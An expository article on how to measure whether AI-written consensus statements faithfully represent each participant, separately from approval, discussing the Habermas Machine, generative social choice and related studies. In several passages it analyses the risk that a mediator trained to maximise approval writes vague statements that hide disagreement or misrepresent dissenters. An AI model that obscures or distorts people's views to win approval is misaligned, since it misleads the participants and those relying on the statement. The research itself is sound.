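# Measuring whether a consensus statement represents each participant, apart from whether the participant approves of it

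## How can a statement represent someone who does not approve of it?

A consensus statement is a text written for a group from its members' opinions, to express what they share or where they stand. Citizens' assemblies, peace talks and summits of governments all produce such texts. Researchers have recently begun using language models, the programs behind chatbots, to write them too. An AI mediator is a system built on a language model that takes the opinions of people who disagree and writes or revises a single statement for all of them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe its main job as combining individual viewpoints into statements that reflect common ground and that participants are likely to approve.

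In the usual procedure, each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The mediator drafts a statement from these opinions, the participants write critiques of the draft, and the mediator revises it. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes this procedure for groups of three to five people, with a mediator that its developers had fine-tuned (trained further on one narrow task) to produce statements with "maximal approval". The best-known such system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which the next section covers. A participant's stated opinion is whatever they wrote or said before seeing any draft.

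Approval is a participant's favourable verdict on a statement, such as agreement, endorsement or a high ranking. It is easy to collect by asking participants. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) asked, "do you personally agree with this statement?" *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in which all participants voted on the final statements using a five-point scale of agreement. The paper treats that vote as a direct measurement of how well each statement represents a point of agreement on all sides.

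Voting seems a sensible way to find common ground, since a statement that people on both sides agree with is common ground, more or less by definition. But a vote doesn't measure whether the statement conveys what any one participant said beforehand. A participant can dislike a statement that reports her view correctly, perhaps because it also gives her opponents' reasons or records that she was in the minority. She can also agree with a statement that leaves out everything she cared about.

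### Faithfulness, coverage and distortion

Faithfulness is how accurately a statement conveys a participant's stated position, whether or not the participant approves of the statement. Each score applies to one statement and one person, so a statement for five people has five faithfulness scores. Their average can be fairly high even when one of them is very low.

A statement can fail a participant by leaving out their points or by distorting them. Coverage is the share of a participant's stated points that the statement conveys. Distortion includes reversing a point, overstating or understating it, and attributing to the participant a point they never made. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) built a reversal into one of their test summaries. The source articles argued that an election police force proposed by Florida governor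 Ron DeSantis would threaten democracy, but the faulty summary said they praised the proposal for strengthening it.

Ri and colleagues also give both failures a simple arithmetic. Let K be the number of key points in the source, g the number of those points that the summary conveys correctly, and b the number of points in the summary that the source does not support or that contradict it. Then:

- coverage = g / K
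- faithfulness, in their sense = g / (g + b)

If a participant made five points, and a statement conveys one of them correctly and adds nothing else, coverage is 1/5, or 0.2, and the second ratio is 1/1. A statement that conveys four of the five points but adds two that the participant never made has a coverage of 0.8 and a second ratio of 4/6, about 0.67. A nearly empty text can therefore get a perfect score on the second ratio, because it contains almost nothing that could be wrong. "Faithfulness" has a wider sense here than in Ri and colleagues' formula, so a statement that omits a participant's position is unfaithful to that participant even if everything it says is true.

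Counting points also has a weakness, because it gives every point equal weight. Someone who writes that she opposes a plan and gives two reasons has made three points. A statement that includes both reasons but omits her opposition has a coverage of 0.67 for her, even though it leaves out the point she would most want a reader to know.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) makes an older, related distinction between "intrinsic" hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, and "extrinsic" ones, which have no basis in it. Reversing or exaggerating a participant's point is roughly the intrinsic kind, and inventing a point is the extrinsic kind. The terms fit consensus statements only loosely, because the source is several people. If one member of a group asked for more buses and nobody else mentioned them, a sentence saying the whole group asks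 for more buses has support in that member's opinion but misrepresents everyone else. Checking the statement against the opinions taken together would miss this, so it has to be compared with each person's opinion separately.

Some proposals measure coverage by group rather than by person. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes sorting similar contributions into clusters and scoring each cluster by the closest match between any clause of the statement and any contribution in the cluster. Grouping is probably unavoidable with thousands of participants, but a cluster can score well because the statement matches one member's contribution, even if another member wrote something rather different. The scheme is a blueprint for others to test. It does keep coverage and endorsement as separate terms, and it adds a penalty for "erasure", the omission of critiques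 that matter.

### Reports and joint positions

A group's statement can be a report, such as "Three of us support this, two oppose it", or a joint position, such as "We support this". A report is faithful if it conveys each view in the group, including views that its writer or most of the group would rather not hear. A joint position presents one view as the group's own, and it misrepresents anyone it counts as holding a view they reject.

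*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) similarly distinguishes between using language models to summarise what people said and using them to aggregate opinions into something the people might collectively support. It also points out that this distinction blurs when a summary reduces many inputs to a single output, because doing so is in effect making a decision about them. A mediator that must turn five opinions into one paragraph is already close to that case.

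"We support this" is ambiguous because "we" has more than one reading. *Modelling collective belief* (Gilbert, 1987) compares accounts of what it means for a group to believe something. On a "summative" account, a group believes something only if most of its members believe it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that a different model, "joint acceptance", is closer to what people ordinarily mean when they say a group believes something.

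On the summative reading, a mediator can write "we support the plan" in a consensus statement when three people out of five support it. The sentence may be true of the group, but readers cannot tell that two members oppose the plan, and it presents both as supporters. On the joint-acceptance reading, the sentence describes what the group has adopted, and a member can go along with it for the sake of a settlement while privately thinking it a mistake. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) uses something like the joint-acceptance reading when it gives a facilitator the task of proposing "mutually acceptable ideas".

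People who have jointly accepted a compromise cannot complain that it misreports their private opinions, because it is no longer about those opinions. This is a decent defence of joint positions, but it applies only after people have accepted them. When a mediator drafts "we support this", no one has yet accepted the draft, so it is either a proposal or a claim about the opinions the participants submitted. If it is a claim, it is already accurate or inaccurate. A dissenter's later vote for the draft is a new fact about the dissenter, but it does not change what the dissenter originally wrote.

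Diplomats often combine joint positions and reports of members' views in one document. In November 2022 the Group of 20, with Russia among those attending, unanimously adopted a declaration at its summit in Bali. The declaration included the sentence "Most members strongly condemned the war in Ukraine", an acknowledgement that there were other views and different assessments, and an agreement to pace interest rate rises carefully (Teresia and Widianto, 2022). The agreement on interest rates is a joint position, while the passage on the war is a report. This presumably made unanimity possible, because a government that rejected the condemnation could still adopt a text recording that most others had issued one. If the sentence had begun "We condemn", it would have ascribed to the dissenting members a view they did not hold. However, the report covers almost nothing of the dissenters' position,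 because it mentions "other views" without describing them.

### An invented example: closing a city centre to cars

The following case and its numbers are invented. They show how two scores for the same texts can diverge, but they are not evidence of how often this happens in real groups.

Five people discuss whether to close a city centre to private cars. P1 and P2 support the closure. P3 supports it if the buses improve. P4 opposes it because the shops would lose trade. P5 opposes it because a disability makes a car necessary. A mediator offers three statements:

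- **Statement A:** "We all want a city centre that is clean, safe and open to everyone."
- **Statement B:** "Three of us support closing the centre to private cars: two for the sake of cleaner air and safer streets, and one only if the buses improve. Two of us oppose it, one because shops would lose trade and one because a disability makes a car necessary."
- **Statement C:** "We support closing the centre to private cars, with exemptions for deliveries and for disabled drivers, and with more buses."

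Each participant gives each statement an approval score from 0 to 1. A careful outside reader, who can consult the five stated opinions, gives each statement a faithfulness score for each participant on the same scale. These scores are overall judgements and are not calculated from either of the ratios above.

| Statement | Score | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
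| A | Approval | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| A | Faithfulness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| B | Approval | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| B | Faithfulness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| C | Approval | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| C | Faithfulness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 |

From highest to lowest, the statements rank A, C, B by mean approval and B, C, A by mean faithfulness. A mediator trained only to raise mean approval would learn to choose A, while one trained only to raise mean faithfulness would learn to choose B.

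Statement A gets its high approval by avoiding the question. Nobody in the group opposes a clean and safe centre, and the text does not mention cars. No participant could call any of it false, but someone who read only A would not learn that the group had discussed a closure and split over it. Lazar and Manuali write that approval alone cannot establish that a generated statement is a substantive advance, since such statements may be "simply vague enough to obscure disagreement". They suspect this but do not measure it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues, several of whom built the Habermas Machine, concede that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. They add that the statements from their small groups were informative, so a statement like A is a risk of the method but not a certain result.

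Statement A is also misleading as a whole, apart from what it omits. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, write of summaries that "project a consensus that does not exist". In their experiments on film reviews, some strong models, including GPT-5, combined conflicting reviews reasonably well, but the same set-ups did much worse with smaller or differently trained models. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) likewise calls for ways to represent diverse views without collapsing them into "false consensus", and for evaluations of deliberative quality instead of user satisfaction. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, tried to score quality separately from support. They built a tool on which students practise writing policies that others could accept. The tool predicts how much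 support a draft would get, but the researchers' rubric for quality has separate marks for how specific the text is, whether it gives reasons and whether it acknowledges other perspectives. Statement A would do badly on all three.

Statement B conveys P5's verdict and reason almost perfectly, yet P5 gives it an approval score of only 0.5. Approval is held down because B gives no participant the result they wanted. P1 wanted a text in favour of closure, but B only reports how many participants take each side, and P4 and P5 see themselves on the losing side. The approval question is also awkward to ask about a report. Asked "do you personally agree with this statement?", P4 might say yes, because two participants do oppose the closure, or no, because P4 disagrees with the closure that the majority supports. Two people with the same opinion of B could give it quite different scores, depending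 on how they understood the question.

Statement C is a joint position, and its scores vary most from person to person. P3's own position matches the group's, and both measures are 0.9, as expected. C presents P5 as supporting a closure that P5 opposed, but its exemption for disabled drivers conveys P5's reason, so its faithfulness score for P5 is 0.6. P5 still approves of C more than of B (0.7 against 0.5), which can be rational because the exemption may matter more to P5 than an accurate record of having objected. C represents P4 least faithfully, with a score of 0.4. Its exemption for deliveries touches on trade, but it omits the customers who arrive by car and counts P4 as a supporter of the plan. This low score is not apparent from the mean of 0.70 or from P4's approval of 0.6.

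## What did the Habermas Machine measure, and what was it trained on?

The Habermas Machine grew out of an earlier DeepMind experiment, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited people in the UK into groups of four or five and asked them political questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Each member wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then drafted statements from the group's opinions, and the members rated the drafts.

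Participants rated the draft on two seven-point scales, one for how much they agreed or disagreed with it and one for writing quality, "regardless of how much you may agree with it". The instructions defined a high-quality statement as one that is clear, coherent and justifies its position. The rating screen showed the participant's own opinion above the draft as a reminder, but Bakker and colleagues did not ask whether the draft conveyed that opinion.

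Earlier research on summarising product and film reviews came closer to measuring representation, because outside judges assessed whether a summary made sense in the light of the reviews. Bakker and colleagues objected that nobody had asked the people who wrote the opinions. They did ask the writers, but the question was whether each writer agreed with the text, rather than whether the text fitted the opinions.

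Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned the drafting model on statements with high quality ratings. They left agreement ratings out of that step so that the drafts would keep taking a variety of stances. They used the agreement ratings to train a reward model, which takes a question, one person's opinion and a draft, and predicts how strongly that person is likely to agree with the draft. The finished system wrote 16 drafts and kept the one with the highest average predicted agreement across the group. The ratings were fairly noisy. Participants rated every draft twice, and the researchers excluded about a third of the raters because their two sets of answers matched too poorly.

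Bakker and colleagues also tried simpler ways of predicting which of two drafts a participant would prefer. Several of these picked the draft whose wording overlapped most with the participant's opinion, and the reward model beat all of them. This suggests that the reward model had learned something besides how closely a draft matches the participant's own words. It doesn't show that people prefer drafts that misreport their opinions, because word overlap is a poor measure of faithfulness.

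One of the paper's printed examples shows how a participant's view can get lost. It was picked at random from statements based on three opinions about a divisive question, in this case the speed limit. One participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones reduced. Another wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes, wastes fuel and costs lives. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. The statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate", then recommended stricter enforcement near schools and educating people about fuel and pollution. This contradicts the participant who wanted lower limits. The statement keeps two of that participant's reasons, but uses them to support an education campaign that nobody had proposed. The example is printed without the participants' ratings, so we don't know whether that participant objected.

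### A test that left opinions out

One experiment in the 2022 paper bears on whether statements depend on the particular people in a group. Bakker and colleagues silently withheld one or two of a group's five opinions from the model, then compared ratings from the people left out and the people included. Included participants agreed more with the statements, by 0.47 of a point on the seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings were only 0.10 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. So the model was using the opinions it received, not just producing text that anyone would like.

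This is good evidence against one kind of failure, but it still measures agreement. An average gap of half a point could arise if the statements represented most of the included people well and a few of them badly. The gap could also understate the damage to people left out, since someone would lose little by being excluded if another member had already expressed their view.

The researchers also tried choosing the draft with the highest predicted agreement from the least satisfied member, instead of the highest average. They found no reliable difference in how much that member agreed with the chosen draft. Even if the rule had worked, it would have protected the person who approves least, who may not be the person the statement represents worst. Bakker and colleagues warned that someone might misrepresent the minority by presenting a statement as unanimous.

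### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler and colleagues developed this system into the Habermas Machine in their 2024 article. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant, usually one of five, privately writes an opinion, which averages 65 words.
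2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla drafts 16 candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, given that participant's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats this process to produce several statements for the group to see.
5. Participants rate and rank those statements, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite from their real rankings.
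6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the favourite. The machine uses the critiques, the opinions and the favourite to produce revised statements, which participants rate and rank in turn.
7. Participants choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method. For each pair of statements, it counts how many voters prefer one to the other. A chain of pairwise wins (A beats B, B beats C) is only as strong as its narrowest win. A statement wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

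An advantage of this rule is that near-identical drafts do not split the vote. It also uses only the order in which each person ranks the statements. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues criticise the averaging in the 2022 system because it assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared directly, and because it may reward participants who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option.

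The reward model in the Habermas Machine is a smaller version of Chinchilla, with 1.4 billion parameters. Tessler and colleagues broke participants' rankings into pairs, each recording that a person had put statement *a* above statement *b*. They then trained the reward model to fit a Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the outcome of a comparison:

P(the participant prefers *a* to *b*) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

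Here *r* is the reward model's score for a statement, given the question and that participant's opinion. If *a* scores one point higher than *b*, the formula gives a 73% chance that the participant prefers *a*. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the rankings people gave.

The reward model uses a participant's opinion only to predict which statements the participant will like. It will learn to favour accuracy if people tend to prefer statements that report their opinions accurately, but it will also learn to favour statements that play down an awkward disagreement if people tend to prefer those. As a side task, the researchers trained it to predict whether a statement would get a high or a low quality rating. They trained the generative model on statements that participants had rated as high quality. Neither model had a training signal for whether a statement conveyed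 what a participant wrote.

Tessler and colleagues removed the system's components one at a time. They report in the 2026 paper that the simulated election, which combines the reward model that predicts approval with the voting rule, contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly.

### What each measurement was about

The two projects also collected many measurements that they didn't use for training. The table sorts these by what we can learn from them about a statement.

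| Measurement | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of agreement with a statement | Participants, 2022 and 2024 | Approval |
| Ranking of the statements | Participants, 2024 | Approval |
| Choice between the initial and revised winners | Participants, 2024 | Approval |
| Predicted agreement or ranking | Reward models, 2022 and 2024 | Predicted approval |
| Gap in agreement between included and excluded participants | Calculated from ratings, 2022 | Approval, as an indirect test of faithfulness |
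| Rating of quality, whatever the rater's own view | Participants, 2022 and 2024 | Text quality |
| Whether a statement is clear, informative, illogical or polarising | Outside raters, 2024 | Text quality |
| Whether it mainly represents its writer's own opinion | Outside raters, 2024 | Faithfulness to the group, indirectly |
| Whether it summarises the opinions fairly, captures the majority's view and includes the minority's | Outside raters, 2024 | Faithfulness to the group or to one side of it |
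| Weight of minority opinions in the statement | Text embeddings, 2024 | Faithfulness to one side, on a single for-or-against scale |
| Whether the final statement or the participant's original text better expresses the participant's current view | Participants, 2024 | Partly faithfulness, partly approval |
| Position on the issue before and after, importance of the issue, reported change of view | Participants, 2024 | None of the three |
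| Whether the participant felt influential or under pressure, and learned about other views | Participants, 2024 | None of the three (experience of the process) |

Only one row reports a question close to "does this represent you?" In the survey after each round, participants chose the final group statement as the best expression of their current perspective in 66.6% of rounds, and their own original opinion in 33.3%. That result is respectable, but a participant who had changed her mind could pick the group statement even if it misreported what she first wrote. She might also pick it because it was better argued than her own opinion, which she wrote in about five minutes.

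### The comparison with human mediators

In the article's best-known result, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This comparison involved 439 of the project's 5,734 participants, in 75 groups of six. Tessler and colleagues randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator, gave that person some training and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. In every round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no critique stage. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length.

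The mediators were amateurs, so the result is little evidence of how the machine compares with professionals. More importantly for faithfulness, the mediators were offered a bonus for winning approval and the machine was trained to win it, so the experiment is a fair comparison of how well each writes statements that people like. Nobody told the mediators to make sure that each member could recognise their own position in the text. With that instruction, they might have written something quite different.

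The article's abstract also describes the machine's statements as more informative, clear and unbiased. Those judgements came mainly from 155 outside raters, who found the statements clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's perspective. The raters also thought the statements were less likely to represent their writer's personal opinion, which is presumably the basis for "unbiased".

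Outside raters' scores showed no statistically significant difference between the machine's statements and the human-written ones in how fairly they summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. These are the two ratings closest to faithfulness, and the machine had no clear lead on them, although it led in approval. A study of this size could miss a small difference, so the two sets of statements may not have been equally faithful. The raters also judged the statements against the group's opinions as a whole, not against each person's separately.

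Approval may also depend on what participants believe about the machine, since they knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. In a May 2025 letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method. They call for research on how such perceptions affect outcomes. Tessler and colleagues allow that people may endorse a statement because they think it came from a fair process, even if it doesn't entirely match their view. We can learn very little about the text from an endorsement given for that reason.

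Critiques did raise approval. In three sets of groups, totalling 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. A further experiment with 245 participants tested whether people simply favour whatever they see last, after putting in more effort. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that was not given them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that did not.

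### Participants changed their minds

Many participants' views had changed after mediation. Tessler and colleagues measured how united a group was by the gap between the share who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. This score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

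Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their groups became no less divided, so seeing other views does not by itself explain the effect. The effect may also not be unique to AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement.

The majority grew more often (in 29% to 32% of rounds) than the minority did (in 20% to 26%). A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, selected to match the UK population, also became less divided. Support there for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. Participants noticed only some of this movement. They reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30.1% of rounds and no change in 60.3%. Because opinions shifted, anyone measuring faithfulness can't use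 a participant's view afterwards in place of the opinion the statement was supposed to convey.

### How much weight did the minority get?

The 2024 article's main evidence on representation comes from text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Tessler and colleagues used embeddings of 768 numbers. For each question they embedded a plain yes ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and a plain no, and drew a line between the two. They then worked out where every opinion and group statement fell along that line. If the scale runs from 0 at "no" to 1 at "yes", the position of a text x is

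p(x) = (e(x) − e(no)) · (e(yes) − e(no)) / |e(yes) − e(no)|²

where e is the embedding. As a check, they compared the position of each participant's opinion with the rating that the participant had given on the issue beforehand. The correlation was 0.64, which means that the embedding accounts for about 41% of the variation in the ratings. It captures people's stances reasonably well across thousands of texts, but it could easily misplace a single person.

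The researchers then treated each statement's position as a weighted average of the positions of the group's opinions:

p(statement) ≈ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₅p₅

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The minority's weight is the sum of the weights of everyone on the smaller side of the issue. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the initial statements was 0.29, in proportion to their size. After critiques, their weight rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than their share. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and that the revision then moves towards the minority.

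On average across groups, the Habermas Machine did not learn to please the majority and ignore everyone else, although a mediator trained on approval could in principle do so. Its statements also tended to be compromises, since 96% of them fell within the range of their group's opinions.

The calculation measures only where a text falls between yes and no, so it does not show that the machine represented any one participant accurately. In the invented dispute over closing a city centre to cars, suppose the three supporters score 1 and the two opponents score 0. A statement that gives the opponents their proportional weight of 0.4 scores 0.6. The sentence "On balance we lean towards closing the centre" might score 0.6, and so might a careful account of who supports the closure, who opposes it and why. The calculation sets aside the rest of the embedding, including most of what distinguishes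 one reason from another.

It also can't separate the two opponents, one worried about shops and the other with a disability. Both have the same position on the line, so any division of the 0.4 between them predicts the same score. A statement could devote a paragraph to the shops and never mention disability without changing the minority's weight.

Averaging also hides variation between groups. An overall weight of 0.29 could come from groups that all treated their minorities proportionately, or from some statements that ignored the minority and others that gave it twice its share. "Over-weighted" also describes a statement's position, and a statement that over-weights the minority is not necessarily more faithful to participants' views. A revised statement that moves towards the minority may describe the dissenters better but the majority worse, or may express a midpoint that nobody in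 the group holds.

### What its developers say now

Tessler and colleagues (2026) call the embedding measure imperfect, though for a different reason. They point out that common ground often involves new ideas and framings, not just a combination of the initial opinions, so a good statement may not resemble any of those opinions. They describe common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. This is close to Gilbert's joint acceptance, and it gives us reason to expect some distance between a consensus statement and the opinions participants stated.

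The paper asks how to ensure that statements derive "fairly and faithfully" from participants. For the reward model, however, faithfulness means predicting everyone's rankings to at least a basic standard, and fairness means doing so equally well for everyone. The paper raises the concern that the model may do worse for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, because the simulated election would then count the wrong vote for them. It suggests showing participants the predictions so that they can correct mistakes. This would help the machine predict which statements a person prefers, which is separate from whether a statement reports that person's views correctly. The paper calls for more theoretical and empirical work on measuring how different perspectives relate to the group statement.

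## What do participants' own ratings of representation tell us?

An obvious way to find out whether a statement represents someone is to ask them. The developers of the Habermas Machine mostly asked participants whether they agreed with a statement. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) asked people whether they supported a policy and whether they trusted the process that produced it. Other researchers have asked about representation more directly. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) asked Americans how well short statements about abortion captured their views. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked people both whether an AI's answer to a political question included their view and whether they approved of the answer. The creators of DeliberationBank, a data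 set of people's ratings of deliberation summaries, also asked about representation.

The questions sound alike, but a favourable answer means something different in each case.

| Wording | Used by | What a favourable answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "do you personally agree with this statement?" | Tessler and colleagues | The participant accepts what the text asserts |
| "How well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" | Fish and colleagues | The text comes close to the participant's whole position |
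| "This AI response includes my view" | Stray and colleagues | The participant's view is somewhere in the text |
| "I approve of this AI response" | Stray and colleagues | The participant likes the text, for whatever reason |
| A statement about trusting the process | Konya and colleagues | The participant has confidence in how the organisers went about it |

"Capture" is a stricter standard than "include". In the invented dispute over closing a city centre to cars, P5 would probably say that statement B, the report of both sides, includes P5's view. P5 might still deny that B captures it, because most of B is about what other people think. Asking whether a text captures a participant's view therefore suits a text that presents one viewpoint, but leads to lower ratings for a report because it covers other people's views, as it is meant to.

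Neither wording separates omission from distortion. Someone whose main point is missing and someone whose main point is reversed might both answer "poorly".

### Trust in the process

Trust is the furthest of these from faithfulness, as the results of Konya and colleagues show. They developed guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. For each topic, a first group of 250 or 300 Americans held a discussion on Remesh, an online platform. GPT-4 turned the responses popular across demographic groups into draft clauses. Experts suggested changes, a second group gave feedback, and a third group of about 1,000 people voted on the finished guidelines. Support was 75% for the guidelines on medical advice, 78% for vaccines and 81% for conflicts.

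Across all the groups, 75% of participants tended to trust the process. The share rose from 69% in the first groups to 76% in the second and 82% in the third. Nobody had written the guidelines yet when the first groups took part, so their trust could not have been a judgment of whether a text represented them. People in the third groups trusted the process most, although they arrived after the guidelines were finished.

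Konya and colleagues describe "representativeness" as how well a policy reflects the informed public's consensus, but for the finished guidelines they report support instead. More people supported the guidelines after rating each clause than before. Rating the clauses may have made people better informed, or more used to saying yes.

### Five statements about abortion

Fish and colleagues wanted a slate of statements rather than one statement for everyone. A slate is a short list of statements that together represent a population in proportion to how common each view is. In an August 2024 pilot, 100 US residents answered four open questions about abortion, summed up their position in three sentences, and rated five example statements.

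GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, then drafted statements for clusters of people with similar views and predicted how each of the 100 people would rate each draft. The procedure ranked the drafts by their 20th-highest predicted rating and put the top one first on the slate, so that at least 20 people were predicted to rate it well. It assigned that statement to the 20 people expected to rate it highest, set them aside, and repeated the search among the remaining 80, and so on until the slate had five statements. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale when the researchers tested them on example statements that people had rated.

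All five statements are in the first person and three sentences long. Three say abortion should be legal and are nearly interchangeable. One says it should be illegal in most cases. The last opposes abortion as a form of birth control but would permit it when the mother's life is in danger and, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest.

A validation sample of 100 new US residents then rated the slate and a baseline slate, which GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original participants' answers. The instructions said that an ideal summary would "perfectly capture all your thoughts and feelings on abortion", include the reasoning, and be concrete and actionable. The scale ran from "very poorly" (0) through "poorly", "moderately", "well" (3), "very well" and "excellently" to "exceptionally" (6). The researchers gave it more favourable labels than unfavourable ones so that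 people could distinguish a statement they broadly agreed with from one that matched their view in detail.

Once the ratings were in, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average rating. They did the same for the baseline. These are people's ratings of the statement assigned to them:

| Rating of assigned statement | Slate of Fish and colleagues | Baseline slate |
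|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| "Very well" or "well" | 15 | 19 |
| Lower than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 5.31 | 5.15 |

These are very good scores, and participants weren't generous to every text. The mean rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, and people matched with the anti-abortion statement were very critical of the three that favoured legal abortion.

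Much of the high score comes from the matching, though. People were matched to statements using their own ratings, so apart from the limit of 20 places per statement, the mean counts each person's rating of the statement that suited them best. A mean of 5.31 is therefore not comparable with a rating of a single statement that everyone in a group must share. The baseline slate had the same advantage and scored only 0.16 lower, so the elaborate procedure for choosing statements seems to account for little of the high score.

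Fish and colleagues have another reason to prefer their slate, which is a rule they call balanced justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, a slate breaks the rule if there is a group of at least *n*/*k* people and some other possible statement such that:

- everyone in the group would give that other statement a rating of at least θ, and
- everyone in the group gives their own assigned statement less than θ.

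In the pilot, *n*/*k* is 20. The researchers proved that their procedure always satisfies the rule if the language model's drafts and predictions are perfect. Since they aren't, the researchers challenged their slate with statements from the baseline slate, and the baseline with statements from theirs. The largest group with a complaint against their slate had five members, and the largest against the baseline had nine. Both are well short of 20, but a statement in neither slate might have attracted a larger group.

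A more basic limitation is that the people whose opinions went into the statements never rated the finished slate. The ratings came from a validation sample, whose members had not written down their own opinions before reading the statements. The scores therefore measure how well the five statements fit the American public, and can't be used to check whether a statement conveys what a given participant said.

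### Why a slate makes faithfulness easier

A small example in the paper helps explain why several statements can represent people better than one. Suppose there are two people and four possible statements. One statement fits the first person closely and gets 3 from her and 0 from the second person. Another fits the second person closely and gets 3 from him and 0 from her. The other two are compromises, and each gets 2 from both people.

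A slate with room for two statements can include both close fits, so each person has a statement they rate 3. If there is room for only one, a close fit averages 1.5, because one person rates it 3 and the other rates it 0, while both people rate a compromise 2. A mediator limited to one statement would sensibly choose a compromise, and each person would lose a point of fit, because none of the four statements gets a 3 from both people.

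Room for more statements on the slate is not enough if the scoring rule adds up each person's ratings of all of them. Each person's ratings then total 4 for the two compromises and only 3 for the two close fits, so the compromises win even with two places available. Fish and colleagues warn that rules like this would produce "vague, inoffensive statements". Their own rule counts only how well each person's assigned statement fits.

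Slates also have drawbacks. A slate is closer to a report than to a joint position, because it describes where people stand without identifying what they could accept together. It can also leave out small groups. About eight of the 100 original participants most liked an example statement that would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards, but no statement on the slate clearly represents them. The rule allows this because eight people are too few to be guaranteed a statement of their own.

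### The 2025 follow-up

In a follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. A 160-word limit, for example, allows a few long statements or many short ones. The number of people matched to a statement depends on its length, so a view held by nine people in ten should get nine tenths of the words. Giving that view and its opposite equal space would mislead readers about how common each one was, even if each statement were accurate.

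The follow-up also allows for mistakes by the language model. Suppose that its predicted ratings are never off by more than β levels, and that the statements it drafts fall short of the best available by at most δ levels. The guarantee then weakens by 2β + δ levels. On a six-level scale, an error of one level in the predictions would cost two levels of the guarantee, which is a lot. (Other mistakes, in how many supporters a draft attracts and how long it is, raise the size a group needs to have a valid complaint.)

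Boehmer and colleagues tested the new procedure on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its slates had mean scores between 3.39 and 3.87 on a scale of 1 to 6, higher than those of four simpler methods on all four data sets. However, GPT-4o predicted these scores, because the researchers couldn't ask the reviewers and residents. They used a different prompt from the one used to choose the statements, and found a relatively low correlation between the two sets of predicted ratings. They present this as a sign that the evaluation was independent, but it is also a reason for caution, since two good predictions of the same people's ratings should be similar.

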